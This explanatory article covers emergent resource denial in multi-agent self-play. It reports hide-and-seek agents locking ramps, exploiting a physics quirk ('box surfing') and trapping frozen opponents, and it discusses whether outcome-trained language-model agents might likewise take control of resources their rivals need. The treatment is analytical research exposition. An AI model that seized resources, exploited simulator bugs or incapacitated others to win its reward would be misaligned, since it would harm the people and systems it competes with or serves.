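# Resource denial and locking in competitive multi-agent self-play

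## Self-play, outcome rewards and the meaning of resource denial

In competitive multi-agent self-play, computer agents learn a game by playing against copies of themselves or against other agents that are learning at the same time. This training can produce resource denial, in which an agent stops its rival from using something, such as a tool, a patch of food or a doorway. Locking is a form of resource denial in which the agent fixes the thing in place. The best-known case is in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. In its simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to lock ramps and boxes that the seekers could have used. The designers had given the agents a lock action but no reward for using it.

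### What the agent learns from

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by trial and error. The agent observes the environment and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game.

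The quantity that training raises is a total over the rest of the episode, and not merely the next reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this total, the return, as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by being quick. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

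An agent trained to increase its return can learn a step that brings no reward itself. Suppose that opening a door gives a reward of 0 and reaching the treasure behind it gives a reward of 1. Episodes in which the agent opens the door have higher returns on average than episodes in which it doesn't, so training makes door-opening more frequent. Training would reinforce closing a door on another agent in the same way if that were the useful step.

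An outcome reward depends only on the result, such as winning, staying hidden or completing a task, and not on the steps that led to it. It can arrive at any time. Baker and colleagues rewarded their hiders at every time step once play began, but only for being out of sight.

A shaped reward adds bonuses for intermediate steps that the designer believes are helpful, but these bonuses are easy to get wrong. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the best policy stays the same if the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose having the ball has potential 0.5, not having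 it has potential 0, and γ is 0.9. Gaining the ball then adds 0.45. Losing it on the next step subtracts 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45, so the two cancel. Multiplying all rewards by a positive factor also preserves the best policy, but any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

Resource denial is more surprising when agents receive an outcome reward than when they are rewarded for the denial itself. If a designer rewards agents for grabbing ramps, there is little to explain when they do it. Under an outcome reward, grabbing ramps is not rewarded directly, so the behavior must have come from its effect on the result or from chance.

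Outcome rewards are often sparse, meaning that they are zero for almost every state and action. An agent that starts out moving at random may therefore go a very long time without a success to learn from. Two remedies are reward shaping and a well-matched opponent.

### Self-play and the autocurriculum

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The term also covers training against separate agents that learn alongside the agent. In a symmetric game such as chess, one policy can play both sides. Before Black moves, the program swaps the two players' pieces in the board description, and the policy chooses a move as if it were White.

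Self-play is attractive because it gives an agent an opponent exactly as strong as itself. A beginner who always loses to grandmasters or always beats toddlers can't tell from the results which moves were good. Against a current copy of itself, an agent both wins and loses, so training has different outcomes to learn from, and the opponent improves as the agent does. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, describe such a partner as "neither too strong nor too weak", and point out that an agent in self-play learns to exploit its own errors, which gives it a reason to correct them.

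Leibo and colleagues also coined the term autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that somebody has arranged to direct the learning, typically from easy to hard. An autocurriculum is a series of new problems that learning agents set one another, with no designer choosing them. The paper illustrates the idea with a solitaire game on a 19-by-19 grid, in which one player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after every black one, the game becomes Go, which has challenged players for millennia. The board is the same in both games, so the added difficulty comes from the other player.

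The mechanism depends on the best response, which in game theory is the strategy that gets the highest reward against a given opponent strategy. When one side changes its play, the other side's best response may change too, and a policy that used to get high rewards starts to get low ones. Training then changes that policy. This is a kind of exploration, driven by the failure of the old solution rather than by an explicit aim to explore. Once the policy has adapted, the first side faces a changed opponent.

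Self-play does not guarantee that the problems get harder. In rock-paper-scissors, each move loses to another, so the moves can't be ranked and two learners can cycle through the same three indefinitely. Forgetting has a similar effect in more complex games. If an agent forgets how to beat an early version of itself, that version's tactics can return. Successful self-play programs therefore usually train agents against many varied older versions as well as the newest one.

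### Opposed and partly opposed interests

Much depends on how the players' rewards relate to each other, which a small invented game can illustrate. Red and Blue are in a walled yard with a shed that contains the only ladder. A player who is alone on the shed roof when the bell rings gets +1, and the other player gets −1. If both players or neither are on the roof, each gets 0.

This contest is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Red and Blue have nothing to bargain over, since no outcome is better for both than any other. Two-player zero-sum games also suit self-play best. When both players can see everything about the position, as in chess, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Murphy warns that in other games, including those with hidden information, self-play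 can cycle through strategies and produce policies that a new opponent easily exploits.

The game changes if there is fruit on the roof and each player is rewarded for the fruit it picks. For example, each player might get 3 if they take turns with the ladder. If Red keeps the ladder while Blue is willing to share, Red gets 4 and Blue gets 0. If they fight over it, each gets 1. The players' interests are now partly opposed and partly shared, which makes this a mixed-motive game. Mixed-motive games belong to the larger class of general-sum games, in which the rewards need not add up to zero.

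With these numbers the fruit game is also a social dilemma as Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues define it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Their definition requires that mutual sharing give a player more reward than mutual fighting (3 against 1), being the only one who shares (3 against 0), or an even chance of being the one who hoards or the one who goes without (3 against an average of 2). It also requires a temptation not to share, which can be greed, if hoarding against a sharer gives more than sharing (4 against 3), or fear, if fighting gives more than being the only sharer (1 against 0). The fruit game has both. Keeping the ladder from Blue now lowers the total reward from 6 to 4, or to 2 if Blue fights back, whereas in the contest on the roof the total was zero whatever the players did.

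### One ladder, five behaviours

The following working definitions describe what an agent does during the contest, without implying anything about what it intends.

Red can fetch the ladder, climb it and stay on the roof. This is resource acquisition, getting hold of something in order to use it.

Red can instead hide the ladder behind the shed. This gets Red no higher, but Blue cannot climb the ladder without finding it. Resource denial means preventing a rival from using something, whether or not one uses it oneself. Hiding is a rather weak form of resource denial, because a rival that searches long enough will find what was hidden.

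Locking is a form of resource denial in which one side fixes an object in place so that the other side can neither move nor release it. Red does this by bolting the ladder to the shed floor. If Blue could undo the bolt as easily as Red, the lock would do little more than delay Blue briefly. In hide-and-seek, the rules of the simulation prevent this by allowing only the team that locked an object to unlock it. Breaking the ladder would also deny it to Blue, but locking it lets Red unbolt and use it later.

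Red can also leave the ladder alone and stand in the doorway of the shed. This is exclusion, which denies rivals a resource by keeping them out of the area that holds it. It covers everything in the shed, including things Red has not noticed. But Red has to stay at the door, whereas a bolt keeps holding after Red leaves. An agent that can build a wall or shut a gate can exclude rivals without standing guard.

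The last possibility is to tie Blue up, which leaves the ladder free but Blue unable to take it. Incapacitation means stopping the rival from acting, instead of removing what it needs. It restricts the rival more than the other behaviours do, since a bound player cannot climb, search, unbolt or retaliate. Many multi-agent games have a mild version in their rules. In the apple-gathering game from a 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues, a player can fire a beam, and two hits take the other player out of the game for a fixed time. The researchers call this tagging. Neither player receives any reward for it, so its only possible benefit is a period of less competition for the apples.

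In practice the categories overlap, especially taking a thing and denying it. Suppose the ladder holds one climber at a time. Blue cannot use it while Red is climbing, so Red's climb counts as both acquisition and denial under the definitions. One way to find out whether the denial helps Red learn the behaviour or is only a side effect is to change the yard and train again. Without Blue, Red would still learn to climb, because being alone on the roof is still rewarded. Now suppose that Red, once up, hauls the ladder onto the roof. Without Blue, this would not change the result, so training would give Red no reason to do it. Adding a second ladder is another test. Red can ignore the spare if it gains only from climbing, but has to deal with both ladders if it gains from keeping Blue on the ground.

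The test requires retraining. A policy that learned its game with Blue present may well haul up the ladder in an empty yard, because its training never gave it a reason to act differently when Blue is absent. We can therefore learn less than we might hope about why an agent acts as it does by watching it after training, or by describing its behavior with words like "sabotage" or "hoarding".

Locking, guarding and similar behaviors can be read in two ways as evidence about training on outcomes. On the strong reading, an agent rewarded only for results will tend to take control of whatever its rivals need, in any setting rich enough to allow it. On the weaker reading, the rules of particular games, which included a ready-made lock action, made denial an effective way to get reward, and competent learners discovered it. The two readings lead to different expectations about systems outside games.

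This bears on whether language-model agents, which act over many steps through tools, code or game moves, should be expected to do the same. The comparison has some basis, because developers train such models partly on outcomes. Murphy explains that in mathematics and programming, a checker compares the final answer with the correct one or runs tests on the code, and the model's reward depends only on the result. Developers can also score the intermediate steps, but a model that can do this scoring is usually harder to train.

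There are also two reasons to doubt the comparison. Red begins by moving at random and has no information beyond the yard, while a language model begins with training on a vast amount of human writing, which includes many examples of people locking doors and hiding ladders, but also of people sharing. A language model may also have no rival. Murphy notes that in many systems called multi-agent, the "agents" are a single model given different prompts, with no rewards of their own to compete for.

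## How hide-and-seek agents learned to lock ramps and boxes

The hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020 is useful for studying how denial develops, because the reward depends almost entirely on who can see whom. Even so, the hiders learned to carry ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

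### The rules of the game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena inside a physics simulator. Agents can grab and drag the boxes and ramps in the arena, but they can't move its rooms and walls. Each agent receives positions as numbers instead of images, and only for objects and other agents that are in front of it and in its line of sight.

An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Every seeker gets the opposite reward, which makes the game zero-sum between the two teams. A hider that is seen lowers its teammates' reward as much as its own, so each hider has a reason to protect the others.

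According to OpenAI, the reward's one other term penalises agents for going too far outside the play area. This penalty is unrelated to boxes or ramps.

Agents on both teams can lock objects, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. This makes it easier for the hiders to deny objects to the seekers, because the hiders have 96 steps alone with everything in the arena before the seekers can lock anything. Whatever the hiders lock in that time stays locked against the seekers for the rest of the episode.

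### Six stages

The agents began by moving at random. New tactics then appeared in this order:

| Episodes so far | Team | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build forts out of boxes and walls |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
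| About 380 million | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the fort ("box surfing") |
| About 458 million | Hiders | Lock all the boxes in advance |

The 458 million figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also reports that surfing began after almost 390 million episodes. The other figures come from Baker and colleagues.

The hiders first used locking when they built forts, pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them so that seekers couldn't pull a box aside and look in. Locking a box this way is both acquisition and denial, because the hiders use the box as a wall and the seekers can't move it.

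The ramps are a clearer case of denial because hiders inside a fort have no use for them. Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena helps the hiders only by stopping the seekers from bringing it to the fort. Quanta Magazine also describes hiders dragging the ramps into the fort, which keeps the ramps from the seekers for as long as the fort holds.

A lock stops a ramp from moving, but agents can still climb it, so a ramp locked beside the fort would give the seekers a permanent way in. The hiders had to move the ramp away before locking it.

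The seekers eventually found a way around the locked ramps. They brought an unlocked box to a locked ramp, walked up the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena, which a quirk of the simulated physics allowed. The hiders responded by also locking the boxes, which had been harmless in every earlier stage, so that the seekers had none to move.

The number of episodes between stages varied widely. After the first forts appeared, seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps, but hiders took only 10 million more to respond. Seekers then took about 270 million more to learn surfing, and hiders took roughly another 78 million to learn to defend against it.

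One plausible reason the hiders responded quickly to ramps is that they had already been locking things in their forts for about 85 million episodes. They only had to apply the action to a new kind of object. A seeker, by contrast, had to find a ramp, drag it to the right wall, climb it and drop in, and most of these steps brought no benefit until the last one worked.

According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages, including ramp locking, didn't surprise the researchers, who suspected after ramp locking that the agents had finished learning. They didn't foresee box surfing. The computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski, whom the magazine also quotes, doubted that the result was surprising, since agents had already invented new strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. He and the research team seem to hold similar views on ramp locking. In a game with forts, ramps and a lock action,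 people who understood the rules could see that locking the ramps was sensible.

### Counting locks

Reward alone is a poor guide to what agents have learned in a game like this, because neither team's reward changes if both teams improve equally. Baker and colleagues therefore also recorded how much the objects moved and when agents locked them. When seekers learned to use ramps, ramps moved more during the main part of the game. Ramp locking during the preparation phase then increased.

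These statistics have limits too, because, as OpenAI points out, the total distance an object moves doesn't show its direction. A ramp that travels ten metres might be moving towards the fort or the edge of the arena, and the only way to tell is to watch the episodes.

The counts also give some evidence of division of labour. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, so each member of a three-hider team locked, on average, a little under half as many boxes as a lone hider. A fort may need only a limited number of boxes, or the extra hiders may have spent their time on the ramps. The totals are compatible with either explanation.

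In a footnote, Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. Because the game is zero-sum, the seekers were still gaining, so the last stage was not the final victory for the hiders that it is usually taken to be. Locking the boxes may well have limited the hiders' losses, but it did not stop them.

### How training credits a lock that earns nothing

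Locking a ramp in the preparation phase has no immediate reward, so the hiders can learn it only through its effect on the return.

Suppose the hiders have built a fort and one ramp is still loose. In one episode they lock the ramp, and the fort holds for all 144 rewarded steps. Without discounting, each hider's return is +144. In another episode they leave it unlocked, and the seekers climb in after 40 rewarded steps and keep a hider in view from then on. Each hider's return is then 40 − 104 = −64. The returns differ by 208, although in both episodes the reward was zero at the moment when the hiders either locked the ramp or didn't.

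Discounting reduces this difference, because the benefit of the lock arrives late. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.998, which they list with their other training settings in Appendix B of the paper. If a hider locks the ramp 50 steps before the seekers are free to move, the return from that moment in the episode where the fort holds is

G = γ⁵⁰ · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁴³) = γ⁵⁰ · (1 − γ¹⁴⁴) / (1 − γ)

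With γ = 0.998 this comes to about 0.905 × 125.2, or 113.3. In the episode where the seekers get in, the first 40 terms of the sum count as positive and the other 104 as negative, which gives −43.7. The same calculation with other discount factors shows how much depends on this setting:

| Discount factor γ | Return if the fort holds | Return if seekers enter after 40 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
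| 1 (no discounting) | 144 | −64 | 208 |
| 0.998 | 113.3 | −43.7 | 157 |
| 0.99 | 46.3 | −6.2 | 52.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.0015 |

With a discount factor of 0.998, a reward loses half its weight only after about 346 steps, which is longer than an entire episode, so most of the benefit of locking the ramp remains. At 0.9, locking the ramp would still be the better choice, but a difference of 0.0015 would be almost impossible to detect amid the other variation between games. An agent can learn to prepare this far ahead only if the discount factor gives distant rewards enough weight.

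An episode contains hundreds of actions by several agents, and a high return doesn't show which actions helped. A hider that locks a ramp and then bumps into a wall for 20 steps may still end up with a return of +144. The useful actions stand out over many episodes, but learning this way is slow.

A value function speeds it up. This is a second neural network, which learns to predict the return from the current state of the game. Proximal Policy Optimization, the training algorithm in the experiment, uses these predictions to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In the simplest version, the credit for an action is

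A = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the immediate reward, V(s) is the predicted return before the action, and V(s′) is the predicted return after it. If A is positive, training makes the action more likely.

To continue the example, suppose that seekers get into the fort in half of the episodes where the ramp is loose, but in only a tenth of those where it is locked. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out discounting. With a loose ramp, the expected return is 0.5 × 144 + 0.5 × (−64) = 40. With a locked ramp, it is 0.9 × 144 + 0.1 × (−64) = 123.2. Once the value function has learned these averages, the training algorithm can credit locking the ramp with 0 + 123.2 − 40 = 83.2 as soon as it happens, before the game ends.

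The expression γ·V(s′) − V(s) has the same form as the bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless, with the predicted return as the potential. Here, though, the agents learned from the results of earlier games that a locked ramp is worth more than a loose one, rather than having a designer specify it. The algorithm combines these one-step comparisons with rewards from later steps because the predictions are too poor to rely on alone early in training.

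The credit for locking a ramp also depends on what the seekers can do. Before they learn to climb ramps, a fort is equally safe whether the ramp is loose or locked. The two predicted returns are therefore the same, so locking gets zero credit and training gives the hiders no reason to prefer it. Once seekers start using ramps, the predicted return with a loose ramp drops, and locking gets positive credit. In this autocurriculum, the seekers' new skill makes ramp locking worth learning, while the reward rule and the lock action stay the same.

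### What the progression depended on

The six stages appeared only under certain training conditions, including a large enough batch size, which is the amount of experience the algorithm averages over for each policy update. OpenAI reports that runs with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached ramp locking within the allowed number of episodes. At 32,000 and above, increasing the batch size made training much faster in wall-clock time but had little effect on how many episodes the agents needed.

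Noise probably explains why the runs with small batches didn't learn to lock ramps. Locking helps on average, but in any one game a lucky seeker or a clumsy teammate can hide the benefit. Averaging over four times as many independent samples halves the random error. The runs with small batches had a limited number of episodes, so they might still have learned ramp locking with more.

The value function also needed the whole state of the game as input, including objects and agents hidden behind walls. This extra information was available only during training. When the agents played, each chose its actions from its own observations and memory.

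A hider closing the fort may be unable to see whether the ramp on the other side of a wall, which a teammate is handling, is loose or locked. If both were equally likely, a value function limited to that hider's view could do no better than predict the average of 40 and 123.2, which is 81.6. The prediction would be too high in some games and too low in others, so the hider's actions would get credit or blame for what the teammate did. A value function given the whole state can account for the ramp, which brings the difference between the actual return and the prediction closer to the hider's own contribution.

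Ramp locking also depended on variety in the training environment. In the main experiment, the simulator randomised features such as room layout and object placement. When Baker and colleagues reduced the randomisation and trained again, the agents went through as few as two stages instead of six. Agents that stop at the second stage build forts but never face a seeker that can use a ramp, so they have no reason to lock one.

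Agents trained in a less varied world still competed and had the same goal, but they did not learn to lock ramps. This is a problem for the strong reading of the experiment, which holds that agents with an outcome reward will tend to take control of whatever their rivals need. A defender of that reading can reply that it applies only to rich enough settings, and that removing the variety made this one too poor. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how to tell in advance whether a setting is rich enough.

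The agents' behavior also depended on having opponents. OpenAI compared hide-and-seek with a form of intrinsic motivation that rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, instead of for winning. In one version, a state consisted only of the positions of the boxes, so the agent was directly rewarded for pushing boxes to new places. The agents moved the objects around with no apparent direction, and they had fewer meaningful interactions with objects when the researchers included more information in the state.

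In this comparison, movable objects and a reason to touch them were not enough to produce forts. The hide-and-seek agents had no direct reason to touch anything, but they faced opponents who could get past a badly placed box. The comparison does not isolate the effect of those opponents, because it removes them and changes the reward at the same time.

### Reaching the same tactics with less training

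The hide-and-seek agents trained for hundreds of millions of episodes. If they spent most of that time waiting for rare sequences of actions to succeed by chance, starting them closer to success should save much of it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, using a small version of the game in which two hiders and one seeker share an arena with one room, one box and one ramp.

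A modified game of rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difficulty of learning when a reward depends on a long run of successes. Two players play up to n rounds, and the first player gets a reward only by winning all of them. A draw or a loss ends the game with no reward for either player. When both choose at random, the first player wins all n rounds with probability (1/3)ⁿ, which for ten rounds is 1 in 59,049. A learner that always starts from the first round therefore almost never gets a reward. If it practises the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the amount of practice it needs grows in proportion to n instead of 3ⁿ.

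A seeker learning to use a ramp is in a similar position, because a long sequence has to go right before it gets any benefit. Chen and colleagues stored states that the agents had visited and started 70% of the episodes from one of them, keeping the normal start for the rest. Their method favours a state s with a high weight

w(s) = α · (average change in the value estimates)² + variance of the value estimates

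where α sets how much the first term counts. The change is measured between successive versions of the value functions, so a large change means that the agents are still learning something about that state. The variance compares the two sides' estimates after reversing the sign of one of them. In a zero-sum game these should be equal, so if they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

While the hiders were learning to build a fort, the method often started them inside the room, where they could practise closing it with the box. Later it often started the seeker close to a wall, where it was likely to use the ramp. The agents progressed through running, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence with half as many samples as ordinary self-play using the same underlying algorithm.

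Halving the samples fits the idea that rare sequences were a large part of why training needed so many, though clearly not the only reason. The experiment also repeats the main result on a small scale, since the goal of the game was still only to see or avoid being seen. The replication is not fully independent because Yi Wu worked on both papers.

Surfing is absent from the four stages in this version. This is expected, because once the hiders have used the only box to close the room, the seeker has none left to ride. Which objects are worth locking evidently depends on what the designers put in the arena.

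*AgentGarten* (2026) presents a more recent version of the game, played by a pretrained model that already has knowledge of what a ramp is. There is one hider and one seeker, and the hider prepares the scene before the seeker's turn. The agents see the arena through computer-generated images from their own viewpoint and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they review what happened and add notes to a playbook that they can consult in later rounds.

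Hiders built shelters with panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers crossed walls with a ramp by round 10, after at most 50. The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million episodes. The researchers warn against using these numbers to compare learning efficiency directly, because the earlier agents had to discover how objects work from random movement. A pretrained model already has general knowledge of tools and walls, and mainly has to learn how to apply it in this world. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment, which had been public for seven years.

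*AgentGarten* reports no milestone for ramp locking. Its milestones stop at the point where the 2019 hiders began to take the ramps away. Prior knowledge evidently helps agents learn to build shelters and use ramps much faster, but the paper gives no comparable figure for resource denial.

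## Denial without a lock: removing tools, fencing food and trapping opponents

The hiders in the main hide-and-seek experiment could lock a ramp with a single action that no seeker could undo. They may have denied ramps to the seekers only because the designers had made it so easy. Baker and colleagues describe several variants of the game relevant to this question in the appendix to their paper, including one in which agents cannot lock ramps. Other researchers have run contests with no lock action at all.

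### A ramp that agents cannot lock

The quadrant arena is a simpler version of hide-and-seek with a single room in one corner. The room has one or two doors and contains two boxes. A ramp starts either inside or outside the room, and the seekers always start outside. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp. Both teams lose reward if they take an object out of the arena, so the hiders can't simply throw the ramp away.

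The early stages resembled those of the main game. Hiders pushed the boxes into the doorways and locked them, and seekers learned to drag the ramp to the wall of the room and jump in. The hiders then began pulling the ramp into the room during the preparation phase and closing the doors behind it. Leaving it unlocked at the edge of the arena would only have delayed the seekers, who could have dragged it back. In one recorded game, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over.

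The hiders could therefore deny the seekers the ramp without locking it. They still needed locks, because locked boxes held the doors shut and kept the seekers out.

Agents could lock the ramp in the small arena that Chen and colleagues used, and ramp defence appeared there too. The arenas differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the two results suggest that a lockable ramp is not essential for this stage.

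Training was also sensitive to who could release a lock. When Baker and colleagues allowed only the agent that locked an object to unlock it, rather than anyone on its team, the agents could need drastically more experience to progress, though the paper gives no figure. This may be because untrained agents lock things more or less at random. If a hider locks a box in a useless place, its teammates can't release it as they could under the team rule, so the box stays there unless the same hider comes back.

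In some of the less varied arenas, the hiders used boxes without building anything. With no walls and one hider against one seeker, the hider learned to run away and use a box as a movable shield.

### Forts around food

Two further variants gave the hiders something to gain besides staying hidden. In one, five food pellets lay close together near the centre of the arena. After the preparation phase, each pellet gave the hiders a reward of 1 per time step whenever a hider was close enough and could see it, provided all the hiders were out of the seekers' sight. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food. Their food intake rose as their forts improved, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again once the hiders had learned to defend against ramps.

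The fort blocks the seekers' view and lets the hiders eat in safety. The hiders fence off the food to acquire it, not to deny it to the seekers, who get nothing from eating. The only things the hiders deny the seekers are the ramps, which they again locked at the edge of the arena, and the boxes in the fort's walls.

The other variant has a single pellet that moves. When a hider comes close, the pellet disappears and a new one appears somewhere else in a central square. Three hiders have eight long boxes to build with, and they face two seekers. A small fort is no longer enough, since the next pellet may appear outside it. Baker and colleagues trained agents with three sizes of square:

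| Side of the food square, relative to the arena | Share of the arena's area | What the hiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.8% | A fort around the whole square, after about 15 billion samples |
| 1/5 | 4% | The same, after about 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | 6.25% | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food |

The fractions refer to side lengths, so even the largest square covered only a sixteenth of the arena.

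A simple calculation suggests why the hiders gave up on the food instead of fencing off part of the square. Suppose that a fort covers a fraction f of the square, that each new pellet is equally likely to appear anywhere in it, and that the hiders never leave the fort. Once a pellet lands outside, it stays there and the supply stops. The average number of pellets they eat before this happens is

f / (1 − f)

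This is 1 pellet with half the square covered, 4 with 80% covered and 19 with 95% covered. Only a fort around the whole square keeps the supply going until the end of the game. Most of the benefit therefore comes from closing the last few gaps, and a learner that still builds half-finished forts gets little reward for making them bigger.

The threshold matters because the food was worth just as much in the largest square as in the smallest, and only the difficulty of controlling it had changed. Widening the square from a fifth to a quarter lengthens the boundary by 25%, which was enough for the hiders to abandon food they had previously enclosed completely. This fits poorly with the view that agents trained on outcomes tend to take control of whatever is useful. These agents took control of the food when it was easy enough to enclose, and otherwise settled for the reward from hiding.

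Eight boxes, however, may have been too few to surround the largest square in the time available, in which case no amount of training would have helped. It is also possible that the agents could have built a suitable fort but never learned how. This second explanation is quite plausible, because lengthening the square's side from a sixth to a fifth had already tripled the experience they needed. If it is right, a better learner might have fenced off the food under the same rules.

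### Trapping the seekers

In the food protection game, rewards depend on how much food the seekers collect, not on whether the hiders stay hidden. The arena has outer walls and contains only 50 food pellets, seven long boxes, three hiders and two seekers. The pellets lie at random in a large central square, two-thirds the size of the arena. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, it disappears for good, every seeker gets a reward of 3 and every hider gets -3.

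A game lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move in the first 100, everyone can move in the next 40, and only the seekers can move in the last 60. After the preparation phase, the hiders also get a penalty of 1 for being too close to the outer wall, which the designers added to keep them among the food.

Unlike in ordinary hide-and-seek, the hiders' assigned task here is denial. They can't eat the food pellets themselves and can do well only by keeping the seekers from collecting them. The designers didn't prescribe a method, but they expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible and designed the game partly to encourage this.

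Instead of building such a fort, the hiders had learned, after about 70 billion samples of training, to search the arena for the seekers while they were still frozen, push them into a corner and close it off with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in place, the third hider quickly fetched a box, leaving its teammates enough room to get out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to make the trap more secure. Baker and colleagues call the behaviour "completely surprising".

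The hiders used incapacitation rather than exclusion, and the geometry of the game largely explains why. Suppose each box is one-eighth as long as the arena is wide. Seven boxes placed end to end in a square would then enclose less than 5% of the arena. If the food region's sides are two-thirds as long as the arena's, this fort would protect about 5 of the 50 pellets on average, saving each hider about 16 points. A trap that holds both seekers protects every pellet and saves each hider up to 150 points. It also needs fewer boxes, because the corner already provides two walls.

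The timing also helped, because the hiders had 100 steps to move the frozen seekers, who couldn't dodge or push back. The hiders could not move during the last 60 steps, so standing guard over the food was a poor alternative to building a barrier that would hold without them.

Baker and colleagues describe the hiders grabbing boxes and placing them to form the trap, but don't say whether agents could lock boxes in this game. If they couldn't lock them, a trapped seeker might have been able to pull a box aside, unless the boxes were wedged too tightly or the seekers had never learned to do it. The game is good evidence that hiders will trap opponents instead of fencing off food, but weaker evidence that they can trap them without locks.

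Changing the boundary penalty affected the details of the tactic and the speed of learning:

| Penalty for hiders near the wall | Samples needed | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | Trapped the seekers, with one hider staying inside the trap |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | Trapped the seekers and got out |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner |

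A penalty throughout the game discouraged the hiders from walking the seekers into a corner, but the hiders found a way to corner the seekers from further away. The tactic evidently didn't depend on one particular penalty. However, the seekers were frozen during preparation in all three versions, so we can't tell from these results how much the tactic depended on opponents that couldn't move.

### Evolved creatures and a single cube

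Contests over a resource produced denial long before hide-and-seek. In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published an experiment in which simulated creatures competed for a cube. The creatures evolved over generations and did not learn during their lives. A program generated a population of typically 300 creatures, each with a body of jointed blocks and a simple control system. After every round of contests, it kept the top fifth and replaced the rest with altered copies and combinations of the survivors. In most runs, two separate species evolved against each other.

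Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube's centre, the first creature's score was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and its opponent got 2 − f₁. At equal distances, each scored 1. A creature that then pushed its opponent three times as far away would score 1.5, exactly as if it had cut its own distance to a third. There is a limit to how close a creature can get to the centre of a solid cube, however. After that, it could improve its score only by moving the opponent away or by wrapping itself around the cube, for which the scoring gave extra credit.

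Many of the creatures denied the cube to their opponents without anything like a lock. Some pushed the other creature away, and others covered the cube. One large creature nudged the cube aside and incapacitated its smaller opponent by pinning it down. Keeping the opponent away from the cube was part of the score, so selection found methods for a goal that already included denial, as in the food protection game.

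When Sims played the most successful creatures from different runs against each other, the overall winner was a two-armed creature that knocked the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. This is mainly acquisition rather than blocking, although it also leaves the opponent reaching for where the cube had been. With one light object and eight seconds to play, taking the cube quickly worked at least as well as guarding it. Sims also noted that most creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponent did, so their blocking was usually a fixed routine that had worked in earlier generations.

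### Blocking and toppling

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to train simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" for four physical contests. The contests had no tools to lock or hide. The winner generally received a reward of 1,000 and the loser −1,000.

In three of the four games, stopping the opponent was part of the rules, so the agents did not discover denial for themselves, though videos of them wrestling and blocking can easily give that impression. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent has to stop the other from reaching a goal line. In Kick and Defend, one agent has to keep the other's ball out of the goal. The agents did work out how to do these things, sometimes inventively. For example, one blocker learned to raise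 its hands, and its opponent learned to duck.

Run to Goal is a better test because interfering with the opponent helps an agent only if it then reaches its own goal. Two agents start face to face, each with a goal behind the other, and the first to reach its goal wins. If neither does, both receive −1,000, the same as for losing. The ants still learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs. The humanoids mostly avoided each other and ran, occasionally colliding.

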